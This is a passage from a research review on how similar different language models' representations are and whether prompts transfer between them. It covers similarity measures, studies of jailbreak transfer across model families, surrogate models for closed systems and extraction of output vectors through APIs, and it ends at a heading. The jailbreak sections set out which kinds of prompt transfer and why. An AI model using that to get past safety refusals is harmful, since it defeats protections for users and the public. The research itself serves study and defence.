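Another experiment suggests that the probes use broad similarities between texts. The researchers hid which anchor was which and matched the anchors across models by the distances between them. Only 21% of the matches were correct, yet the probes kept more than 90% of their original AUROC.

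### What does a fitted map prove?

If a map between two models works on texts and behaviours it was not fitted on, a correspondence between the models can be learned. The harmfulness results are good evidence of such a correspondence. A map fitted on texts about other subjects let a direction from Qwen change most of what Llama 2 wrote in response to harmful requests. This would be very unlikely if the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways.

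However, the map only has to put the direction in roughly the right place, because the target's later layers then produce the behaviour. Suppose one model refuses whenever a request looks harmful enough, while another also considers the user's apparent reason for asking. Pushing either model far enough along its harmfulness direction could make it refuse or comply, so the direction would appear to transfer perfectly, even though the models would still respond differently to a harmful-looking request from someone with a good reason to ask.

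## Does similarity between two models predict that a prompt will transfer?

Translating a direction takes a separate map for every pair of models. A simpler approach is to give each pair a single score for internal similarity and check whether prompts transfer more often between pairs with higher scores. If they do, a prompt that works on both GPT and Claude might be evidence that the two represent text in similar ways.

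*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one network learns from text and another from pictures. Text and pictures both reflect the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should end up with a model of that world. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects, much as these networks learn only from text or pictures of the world.

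"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect models to develop more similar representations as they become more capable. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from than one that does a single task. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tests had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision models.

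### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues used a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Both models read the same collection of texts. For each text, the researcher finds the *k* other texts with the closest activations in each model, then compares the two lists. Suppose *k* is 3 and a text has the neighbours {a, b, c} in one model and {b, c, d} in the other. The lists share two texts out of four different ones, so

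overlap = |{b, c}| / |{a, b, c, d}| = 2/4 = 0.5

Huh and colleagues divide by *k* instead, which gives 2/3 for the same lists, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Neither version depends on how many numbers an activation contains or which way its axes point, so researchers can compare Llama with Qwen without fitting a map between their activations.

The highest score Huh and colleagues found between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, which means that the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of the 10 neighbours for each item. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) by chance, where *k* is the number of neighbours per item and *n* is the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 0.01. So 0.16 is well above chance but far below 1, and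 Huh and colleagues left open whether it indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment.

### Neighbours or distances?

Larger models can also look more alike than they are. With some measures, wide activations produce a positive score even when two models have nothing in common. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair, whose score can be high by chance. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture, recomputed the best score each time, and counted only the part of the real score that exceeded nearly all of the shuffled scores.

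This changed the results for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all the items at once. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models come to agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that CKA differs from neighbour overlap both in covering the whole collection and in depending on distances. They joined all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length and compared which links two models shared. Agreement on the links rose with ability too, but it weakened when the links also had to be similar in length.

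Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that such a network always links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. They also argue that CKA may have lost its trend because of how the correction handles the choice of layers, which would leave open whether the models agree on overall geometry. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation.

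This dispute matters for prompts because neighbour overlap is an easy test to pass. Two models could place every harmful request next to the same other harmful requests and still differ in which requests they refuse.

Two models can also score high on similarity for reasons other than what they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports more similarity between untrained models (a CKA of 0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). Some of this could be the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe, but a shared architecture probably accounts for part of it. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model selects an answer. Two models could therefore process a prompt similarly but respond to it differently.

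### Refusal failures in twenty models

The most direct test of a link between similarity and transfer uses jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) altered each of 313 harmful requests in 33 ways, which gave 10,329 inputs. They ran every input ten times on each of 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and collected about two million answers.

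A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request. A prompt's strength on a model was its average score over the ten answers, and the prompt counted as a success if the best answer scored at least 0.5. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how well strength on one predicted success on the other, using AUROC averaged over both directions.

AUROC measures whether the same prompts work best on both models, not how many work. Suppose only two of 100 prompts succeed on the target, and they are the two strongest on the source. The AUROC is a perfect 1, even if another 50 prompts succeed on the source and fail on the target.

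The similarity score compares two models' lists of the 100 nearest neighbours for each of 10,000 harmless instructions. If the models share *s* of the 100 on average, their score is *s*/(200 − *s*). Unrelated models would share about one neighbour by chance, for a score of about 0.005. Scores above 0.5, or about 67 shared neighbours, were rare.

No pair with high similarity had weak transfer, but some pairs with low similarity had strong transfer. In a seminar, Angell (2026) described the overall correlation as loose. Similarity may have been enough to make these models fail on the same prompts, but it wasn't necessary. A jailbreak that works on both GPT and Claude therefore doesn't show that their internal representations are similar. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that altered inputs can transfer because models share an input space, whereas altered activations generally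 don't transfer unless the models' internal geometries are sufficiently aligned.

Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the relationship gets stronger with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and they form 15 pairs, four of which are within a family.

Models from the same family were generally more similar than models from different families. Models in a family also often share training data, and probably safety training, which could make them fail on the same prompts regardless of their measured similarity. Of the 190 pairs among the 20 models, 57 are within a family. The correlation among the other 133 pairs would be a better guide to whether similarity predicts transfer between families.

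The choice of layer also favours a positive result. Angell and colleagues took activations from four-fifths of the way through each model because that point predicted transfer best, so some of the correlation may come from choosing the layer after seeing the results. They could check this by choosing the layer using some of the models and testing it on the rest.

Measuring overlap only on harmless instructions means it can't simply reflect which requests both models refuse, but it may miss the differences that matter most for refusal. A listener at Angell's seminar pointed out that the same model before and after refusal training would represent harmless prompts almost identically but refuse very different requests. Angell replied that a correlation found with harmless prompts is the stronger result, but accepted that counterexamples are possible. The study didn't include such a pair, because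 all 20 models had already had safety training.

A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona-based prompts transferred far more often than cipher-based ones. The researchers suggest that natural-language prompts exploit representations the models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of individual models. As with the spiral personas, a simpler explanation is that all the models can understand a request to play a part, but some can't read the cipher.

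### Training one model to resemble another

Angell acknowledged that similarity might only be a proxy for whatever causes transfer. To test this, the researchers tried to raise similarity directly. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained the smaller model on the larger one's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included about 5,000 of the smaller model's own refusals, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

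The overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen2.5-14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, which means the two went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Transfer from student to teacher also rose in all three pairs, though less in the pairs of smaller models. It rose both for the original inputs and for new prompts that the researchers searched for on the student.

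Training changed only the student, so the original inputs worked exactly as well on the teacher afterwards as before. Transfer here is the teacher's average score on the prompts that were strong on the student, and training changed which prompts those were. Suppose ten prompts work on the student and four of them also work on the teacher. If training makes the student refuse three of the other six, transfer rises from 4 in 10 to 4 in 7, although no prompt has become more effective.

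One type of prompt had worked very well on Qwen and poorly on Llama. After Qwen, the student, was trained on harmless answers from Llama, the teacher, it began to refuse this type of prompt. The student's weaknesses came to match the teacher's more closely partly because the student lost some that the teacher didn't share. The new prompts are better evidence that similarity helps prompts transfer, because those the researchers found on the trained student worked better on the teacher than those they found on the student before training.

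It is still unclear whether similarity caused the transfer. The training also changed what the student writes, and a student that has learned to answer like Gemma will probably fail on some of the same prompts. Its activations could have become more similar to Gemma's as a by-product. The timing gives some reason to suspect this, because the overlap jumped early in training and then levelled off, but transfer didn't follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues think the curves differ because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. That may be right, but we would also expect the curves to differ if similarity at that layer wasn't the cause.

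One of their control experiments could help settle the matter. They trained a small Llama model on a larger one's answers, and the overlap between the two hardly changed. If transfer between the two models rose anyway, something other than the measured similarity must have raised it. Training a student model on a third family's answers would also help, by showing whether transfer to the original target rises just as much.

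Whatever the cause, models from companies that train on each other's outputs could come to fail on the same prompts, much as Conmy's student models picked up behaviours from another family's harmless answers.

### Nonsense strings

Older evidence was less favourable to transfer. An earlier team had used a computer search to find strings of mostly meaningless text that stopped models from refusing, and reported that the strings also worked on other models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that claim on 13 open models, measuring each string's induced effect rather than the raw rate of harmful answers.

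Transfer was inconsistent. Strings found on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. Models trained on preferences between answers were especially resistant, and on three of them, strings found on other models had no effect on average. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

Some of these failures are only weak evidence against transfer, because there was little effect to transfer. Even on the larger Llama 2 model, the strings found using that same model raised the rate of harmful answers by just 4 percentage points on average. This fits Angell and colleagues' other main finding, that a prompt's strength on the source model helps predict its success on other models. The two studies also used very different prompts. Most of Angell and colleagues' came from a fixed collection that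 nobody had optimised on the models in the study, whereas Meade and colleagues searched for theirs on particular models.

These strings often failed, and Angell said in 2026 that they no longer work well on most models. If they had worked reliably across many families, they would have been better evidence of a shared mechanism than a persona prompt.

### Judging what counts as a success

How researchers judge answers can considerably affect how much transfer they appear to find. The simplest method counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the usual refusal phrases. Meade and colleagues instead used a classifier that detects harmful content, and Angell and colleagues' judge also scores whether the answer would be useful. Angell and colleagues report that weaker judges often count harmless answers as successes and so greatly overestimate transfer.

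Suppose a target model gives 100 answers to a garbled prompt. Sixty are refusals, 30 are confused or off-topic, and 10 help with the harmful request. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases gives a success rate of 40%, while one that counts only the helpful answers gives 10%. The 30 confused answers show only that the target didn't understand the prompt. Garbled text confuses many models, so a lenient judge could find "transfer" in every family a researcher tries.

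Even with a strict judge, ability still has some influence on the results. A weak model may comply with a prompt but give a useless answer, which then counts as a failure of the prompt. Models of similar ability could therefore succeed and fail on the same prompts for reasons unrelated to refusal. If they also have similar representations, as the Platonic hypothesis suggests, part of the link between similarity and transfer could come from ability.

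Scoring a prompt by the best of ten answers makes the result depend partly on luck. A prompt that works 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so two identical models would often get different results. Angell now considers ten answers far too few, because some harmful answers appear only about once in a thousand tries, and ten tries would miss such an answer 99% of the time.

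## What can outputs and open models reveal about a closed model?

Similarity scores, translated directions and probes all require activations from both models. Outsiders don't have these for GPT, Claude or Gemini, so they have to work from outputs, sometimes using an open model as a substitute for the closed one. Outputs contain a lot of information, but even in principle they can't reveal everything about a model's activations.

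### The same outputs from different coordinates

A token's score is *z* · *u*, the product of the model's final activation and the token's output vector. Suppose someone replaces every *z* with *Az*, where *A* is any table of numbers whose effect can be undone, and every *u* with *A*<sup>−T</sup>*u*, where *A*<sup>−T</sup> is the transpose of *A*'s inverse. Each score is then

(*Az*) · (*A*<sup>−T</sup>*u*) = *z*<sup>T</sup>*A*<sup>T</sup>*A*<sup>−T</sup>*u* = *z* · *u*

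so the scores, the probabilities and the text all stay the same.

In the example near the start, the activation was (2, 1), the yes-minus-no direction was (1, −1) and the log-odds were 1. If *A* multiplies the first entry by 10, the activation becomes (20, 1), the direction becomes (0.1, −1), and the log-odds are still 2 − 1 = 1. A second text's activation changes from (1, 2) to (10, 2), which raises the cosine similarity between the two texts' activations from 0.80 to 0.99. Yet no one could tell by prompting the model which version a company is running.

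The same freedom exists at earlier layers, as long as later ones compensate. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) makes this point about activation distances in general. The neighbour overlap used to predict jailbreak transfer depends on such distances, so a low score may partly reflect arbitrary differences in the models' coordinates.

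Steering directions are even harder to identify. In the original example, adding any of (−1, 1), (−2, 0) or (0, 2) lowers the log-odds by 2, so the answer can't show which one was added. Real outputs cover many tokens and would rule out some candidates. But *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that infinitely many directions at a single layer have equivalent effects on behaviour, so even researchers who can see the weights can't identify a unique direction from behaviour.

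### What would equal outputs prove?

If two models gave exactly the same probabilities for every token after every text, we could say more. Let *L* be a table whose rows are the differences between several tokens' output vectors and that of one reference token. The log-odds of those tokens against the reference are then *Lz*. If a second model has the same log-odds, *Lz* = *L*′*z*′, and so

*z* = *L*<sup>−1</sup>*L*′*z*′

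The table *L*<sup>−1</sup>*L*′ is the same for every text, so a single linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) gives a proof along these lines. *All or None* (2024) explains that the result requires both models to have the same number of dimensions and to use all of them.

This would be enough for some purposes, because a property that a linear classifier can read from one model's final activations could also be read from the other's. But editing a particular piece of knowledge may require identifying individual entries, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), and a linear map doesn't preserve those. The result also covers only the final activation. The layers before it can differ in number and design, so the result could hold exactly for two models that reach the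 same output through different calculations.

Real models never match exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues showed in 2025 that a near match in output probabilities guarantees little about how similar the models' activations are. This is because the usual measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, weights each token by its probability. Tokens that the model rarely picks barely affect it, even though their scores also depend on the activation.

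In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that a small average difference in the scores themselves does guarantee similar final activations. They also prove that the squared difference in scores is at most

4(log τ)² / τ

times the KL divergence, where τ is a lower limit on the probability that either model gives any token. With 100,000 tokens, τ can't be more than 1 in 100,000, so this factor is at least 53 million. A KL divergence that looks negligible therefore allows large differences in scores. In an experiment with images, a student trained to match its teacher's probabilities lost much of the teacher's linear structure, while one trained to match the scores kept more of it.

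This is a problem for outsiders because the guarantee requires all the tokens, and the hosted models that Chlenski and colleagues used return only the 19 most likely. Still, independently trained models seem to come fairly close to a linear match in practice. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that linear maps (plus a constant) between models' final activations preserve performance on classification tasks and sometimes on text generation.

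### Distances between predictions

Picozzi avoids the problem of coordinates by comparing predictions instead of activations. For two texts with next-token probabilities *p* and *q*, the Fisher–Rao distance is

2 arccos(Σ √(*pq*))

which is zero when the predictions are identical. Picozzi computed this distance for many pairs of texts and checked whether two models ranked the pairs in the same order, which works even if the models have different vocabularies. Across ten models with up to 7 billion parameters, the average rank correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations.

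So the models' outputs agree closely on which texts call for similar continuations. This may be mostly because the models learned the same language. Picozzi also trained three kinds of network on pairs of artificial languages. Changing the language changed the distances almost exactly as expected, while changing the kind of network hardly affected them. Two models could therefore have nearly the same output geometry but compute it in very different ways.

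### From log-odds to attributions

An outsider can investigate why a model gave an answer by changing the input and measuring the effect on the output. The log-odds of "yes" over "no" are a convenient measure because they are a linear readout of the final activation *z*, equal to *z* · *v*, where *v* is the yes-minus-no direction.

Suppose a model reads a passage and gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.1, with the rest spread over other tokens. Its log-odds are log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08. Without one of the sentences, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, and the log-odds are log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. The sentence's attribution is the difference, 1.86. If removing the sentence moves the final activation by Δ*z*, then

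attribution = Δ*z* · *v* = |Δ*z*| |*v*| cos(Δ*z*, *v*)

The outsider can measure the attribution but not the separate factors on the right, because a change of coordinates changes those factors but not their product.

### When can an open model explain a closed one?

Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, call the open model a surrogate and measure its fidelity to a target at four levels. They compared four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main test was BoolQ, with 3,270 questions and 27,516 deletions, which included sentences of the instructions and the question itself. They scored agreement with *r*², the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other's can explain. These are the medians over pairs of models:

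| Level | What the researchers compared | Median *r*² | Access needed to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds of the answers | 0.72 | Token probabilities |
| Attribution | Changes in log-odds after the same deletion | 0.45 | Token probabilities |
| Mechanistic | Average attention to each sentence | 0.90 | Internals |
| Mechanistic | Size of the change in the final activation | 0.84 | Internals |
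| Mechanistic | Angle between that change and the yes-minus-no direction | 0.20 | Internals |
| Cross-level | Attention in an open model with attributions in another model | 0.002 | Token probabilities |

Chance and measurement noise explain little of the attribution result. The researchers took questions that the models had answered the same way and shuffled attributions among sentences with the same role and position. Agreement fell to 0.175, and for sentences from the passage it fell from 0.40 to 0.02. Repeated runs suggested that noise would still allow a score of at least 0.91 for any pair of models.

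Outputs are better at ruling out a close match between a closed model and an open one than at establishing it. If GPT-4o's final activations were a linear map of Qwen's, and the map also matched their yes-minus-no directions, the two models' attributions would be proportional and *r*² would be close to its ceiling. The scores are below that ceiling, at around 0.45, which counts against such a simple correspondence but doesn't rule out looser kinds of similarity.

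People often informally treat similar attention, the weight each layer gives to earlier tokens, as a sign that two models work alike. Here, attention agreed almost perfectly between open models but was practically no guide to which sentences supported an answer. The test is partly unfair, because attention is never negative, whereas a sentence can count for or against an answer. But even when the sign of the attributions was ignored, average attention explained only 20% of the variation in their size, and about 14% for passage sentences.

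Most of the 0.84 agreement on how far activations move comes from the sentence's role, because deleting an instruction moves every model's activation a long way. For passage sentences, the agreement was 0.60. For these sentences, the size of the movement in an open model still explained about 43% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, making it a far better guide than attention.

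### Is agreement on answers really higher?

The comparison between 0.72 and 0.45 depends heavily on mixing questions whose correct answer is "true" with questions whose correct answer is "false", so it may not show that models agree on answers more than on reasons.

Suppose two models have average log-odds of 3 on true questions and −3 on false ones, with equal numbers of each. Their log-odds vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1, independently of each other. The correlation over all the questions is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so *r*² is 0.81. The correlation among the true questions alone is zero, because the models agree only about which questions are true. Correlations between attributions aren't raised in this way, because subtracting one log-odds value from another removes the average.

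Chlenski and colleagues therefore split the questions:

| Questions | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap almost disappears when the correct answer is the same for every question, and it reverses when the questions are also limited to those both models got right. The reversal is partly a selection effect, because this limit leaves a narrower range of log-odds to correlate. I think the models share their answers and a moderate part of their sensitivity to evidence, but not fine differences in confidence.

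### Other tests and larger models

Across all the tests, agreement on answers exceeded agreement on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons, though the same caution about mixing answers applies. On WinoGrande, where the model fills a blank with one of two options, both were low (0.22 for answers and 0.15 for attributions). On ANLI, where the model judges whether a passage supports a statement, the medians were 0.44 to 0.53 for answers and 0.27 to 0.31 for attributions. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, they were 0.79 and 0.33. ANLI and RACE use a version of the score that covers several answers at once, so their values aren't directly comparable with BoolQ's. They are also less certain for closed models, because the 19 tokens often left out a possible answer. On ANLI, the researchers had to fill in a low value for 14% to 51% of the answer scores.

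On BoolQ, deleting single words instead of whole sentences cut agreement on attributions from 0.45 to 0.17. Agreement fell just as far between open models, whose results are exactly repeatable, so noise can't be the main reason. Models can apparently agree on which sentence matters but disagree on which of its words matter.

The effect of scale is clearest in the smallest Qwen, which has half a billion parameters and agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens. At the top of the range, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with GPT-4o (0.85) slightly more than GPT-4.1 did (0.84). On BoolQ, being in the same family made almost no difference to agreement on answers and a small difference to agreement on attributions (0.49 against 0.44).

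Training a model as an assistant also affects its answers. In the Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the log-odds for true and false questions were further apart in larger models. In the base models, the log-odds stayed near zero at every size up to 32 billion parameters. Much of the agreement on answers may therefore come from assistant training, at least for questions in this format.

An average over a whole benchmark does not show when a surrogate is useful. Chlenski and colleagues tried to identify these cases without using the closed model by measuring how strongly Qwen 2.5-14B's answer to each question depended on a single passage sentence. In the third of questions where it depended most, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions. In that top third, choosing a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o's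 29% of the time, and choosing the one with the most words in common with the question would have matched 63% of the time. Qwen's confidence did not help predict when Qwen would be a useful surrogate.

The method worked with all six hosted models tested, but mainly for questions that Qwen answered "true", which a single sentence can establish. A "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out. Qwen also explained other models' mistakes poorly. When a target got a question wrong and Qwen got it right, the two models shared a top sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the favourable third. This is a serious limitation because mistakes are often what an auditor most wants to explain.

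### How many dimensions do the outputs have?

Each comparison so far has used one or a few directions, but with more token probabilities, an outsider can estimate how many directions a model uses. The model's scores form a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. If *z* has 4,096 entries, every row is a mixture of the same 4,096 basic rows, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The number of basic rows needed is the table's rank.

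*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) cites work by Carlini and colleagues that used this limit to extract the width and output vectors of production models through their public interfaces. Such an attack can recover the output vectors only up to an unknown change of coordinates, because *A* can be chosen freely.

This limit applies to one token at a time and follows from the design of the final layer, so it would hold for an untrained model too. Golowich and colleagues studied a larger table, in which each column stands for a continuation plus a next token. For example, one row could be "The soup was" and one column "too hot, so she" followed by "waited". The final layer's design does not force this table to have a low rank.

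They measured how much each successive basic row adds to the best approximation of the table. These amounts, the singular values, fell roughly as

σ<sub>i</sub> ≈ *C* *i*<sup>−α</sup>

The squared error left after *r* basic rows is the sum of the later σ<sub>i</sub>², which behaves like the sum of *i*<sup>−2α</sup>. That sum stays finite for an endless table only if α is above ½, in which case a fixed number of basic rows gives a chosen accuracy however large the table gets. If α is below ½, the number of rows needed grows in proportion to the table. α was slightly above ½ in most of the trained models (0.536 for OLMo-7B) and about 0.37 in an untrained OLMo.

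The models therefore acquire low rank in training, but it is only approximate. The values are close to the threshold, and the researchers note that the fitted α tends to fall slightly as the table grows. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reports that the average error in a small OLMo model shrank with roughly the −0.1 power of the rank. At that rate, halving the error requires about 1,000 times the rank. The paper also proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn a copy of a low-rank model by querying its token scores, but the proof requires the error to shrink much faster than it did in OLMo.

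### Low rank in each model, or the same structure in all?

Two models can both have low-rank outputs without sharing any structure. For example, each model's outputs on four prompts might follow a single basic pattern, (1, 1, 0, 0) for model A and (1, 0, 1, 0) for model B. Both output tables then have rank 1, but model A groups the first prompt with the second, while model B groups it with the third. Researchers have to compare the patterns themselves to show that the structure is shared.

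Golowich and colleagues did this for every pair of their models, using the same prompts and continuations. The models included Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Mamba, which has a different architecture from the others. The main patterns overlapped far more than random ones in every pair of trained models. A prompt that was roughly a certain mixture of other prompts in one model tended to be roughly the same mixture in another. These results, which come from outputs alone, are evidence of common low-dimensional structure.

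However, random patterns are an easy baseline to beat. Any model that has learned English should continue two biographies of clergymen in similar ways, and the researchers' examples of prompts with similar rows mostly share a topic or a kind of text. As with Picozzi's distances, the common structure could come from the language rather than a mechanism. The models were also small and open.

A further experiment could be the basis for a stricter test. The researchers expressed a target prompt as a weighted mixture of unrelated prompts, then generated a continuation of the target by applying the same weights to OLMo's scores for those prompts. This worked fairly well, and the text still reflected the target when they shuffled the unrelated prompts into nonsense. They had to query OLMo on the target to find the weights. They suggest that another model could supply them, but haven't tried it.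 If mixture weights found using Llama could predict how a closed model continues a prompt, that would be much stronger evidence than overlapping patterns.

Even a very regular curve can reveal little about a model. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri, 2026) reports that when a model's token scores are sorted from highest to lowest, the score at rank *r* closely follows μ − α log *r*, where α is a different quantity from the one above. The fit was almost perfect (an *r*² of about 0.99) in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen, and about as good for random numbers from a bell curve. Training does change the slope, which was 1.4 to 1.7 in trained models and about 0.2 in an untrained one. But sorting discards which token got which score, so two models could follow the same curve and never predict the same word.

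### What is left without token probabilities?

Most of the measurements above can't be made on models that return no token probabilities, such as the Claude and GPT-5 families, which Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out. An outsider can still run a prompt on such a model many times and count the answers.

Suppose 100 runs of the earlier example give 80 "yes" and 10 "no", and another 100 without the sentence give 50 and 40. The estimated attribution is still 1.86, with a standard error of about

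√(1/80 + 1/10 + 1/50 + 1/40) ≈ 0.40

That is accurate enough to show that the sentence matters, but not to rank it against a sentence with an attribution of 1.6. Cutting the error to 0.04 would take 10,000 runs of each version. If "no" has a probability of 1 in 1,000, 100 runs will usually contain none, so the log-odds can't be computed. Repeating the BoolQ experiment with 100 runs per prompt would take about 3.1 million runs, compared with about 31,000 when token probabilities are available.

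Less demanding questions can be answered with less output from the closed model. *TokenPrint* (2026), which tries to identify which models descend from which, compared 13 local models with DeepSeek-V3 by sampling only the first token of DeepSeek's answers. This can show which local model behaves most like DeepSeek on the prompts tested, but not why.

Hosted models can also change during a study. Gemini gave identical results in five repeated runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those Chlenski and colleagues had collected about two months earlier. Comparing a closed model with a surrogate therefore requires collecting both sets of answers at about the same time.

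Counting answers has a further problem with reasoning models, because each run produces different reasoning before the answer and therefore a different final activation. The share of "yes" answers averages over these runs, so its log-odds no longer measure the position of any single activation along the yes-minus-no direction. The counts can still show that removing a sentence changes what the model does.

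## How would a convincing test of transfer be designed?

Counting a closed model's answers can show that a prompt changes its behaviour. To find out whether the effect transfers between families, and why, researchers need to decide what to count, on which models and against which control before they see any answers. Several of the results above are hard to interpret because researchers made some of these choices, such as which layer to compare, afterwards.

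### Fixing the prompt and the prediction

Researchers should start by dividing the model families into source families and held-out families. They search for a prompt on the source families and don't use the held-out families until the wording is final. They need to hold out whole families, because a prompt tuned on GPT-4o has to some extent been tuned on GPT-4.1 as well. A family known to have been trained on a source family's outputs belongs with the sources.

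The researchers then freeze the wording and sampling settings and preregister the test, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting any data. The plan should name one main outcome, its expected direction, the smallest effect that would count, and how to handle refusals. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that preregistration is essential here because data from language models is so cheap to collect that people can try many analyses and report only the ones that work. Someone who tests 20 independent outcomes with no real effect has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant at the 5% level. Lin recommends correcting for the number of main comparisons and labelling everything else as exploratory.

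*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to this design. Its preregistered prediction was that politically loaded wording would pull a model's stance towards the side that uses it. For example, models answered the same policy question about "undocumented migrants" and about "illegal immigrants". The stance moved as predicted in all seven open models and all three closed ones, whether the models chose from a list or wrote freely. The size of the effect transferred less well. Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the open models and 4.2% for the closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in less than 1%.

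Another of their preregistered predictions failed. They expected larger effects in free writing, but the effect of terminology was larger on multiple-choice questions in nine of the ten models. Without the preregistration, readers could not have known that the researchers expected the opposite. An even clearer case is *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which gives the ranges predicted for 12 tasks before any model was run. Capitalising a word was supposed to be a negative control, with a predicted score of at most 0.05, but the average over six models was 0.473.

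### Controls and room to move

The control prompt should differ from the test prompt only in the feature being tested. The prompt about the sound of rain suggested earlier would do this for the self-referential induction. Two other checks show whether the test works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a design that compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, and includes positive controls, which are changes known to have an effect. For claims of experience, a positive control could tell the model to claim to be conscious. If a target model doesn't make that claim even when told to, its failure to respond to the induction is little evidence about self-reference.

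The same design sets equivalence bounds in advance, defining how small an effect must be to count as none. Suppose the bounds are 5 points either way. A 95% confidence interval from −2 to 3 points is then good evidence that the prompt doesn't work on that model, while an interval from −15 to 18 is too wide to show whether it works. Papers would usually report both results as "no significant effect".

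Each prompt also needs several paraphrases, because the result may depend on details that nobody meant to test. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues found in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* that changing only the order of the questions could shift a model's measured personality considerably. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question typically varied by over 0.3 points on a five-point scale. However, paraphrases of one prompt are not independent tests, so success with ten of them is much weaker evidence than success with ten different prompts.

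A model's control rate must also leave room for the predicted change. Claude 4 Opus was already at 100% without the induction, so it could not have shown a rise. Vera Zúñiga describes making this kind of mistake repeatedly, including counting two conditions as agreeing when both were already at the bottom of the scale and could not have disagreed. Researchers can avoid this by measuring control rates first and deciding which models can be tested before they look at any results from the test prompt. For a prompt that should raise a behaviour, they might require a control rate below 60%.

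The sampling temperature can also hide or exaggerate a prompt's effect. Suppose a model says "yes" 60% of the time and a prompt raises this to 90%. At temperature 0, it says "yes" every time in both conditions and the effect disappears. If the prompt instead raises the rate from 45% to 55%, temperature 0 turns a 10-point effect into a 100-point one. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and recommends repeating the questions or using token probabilities.

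### Blind scoring

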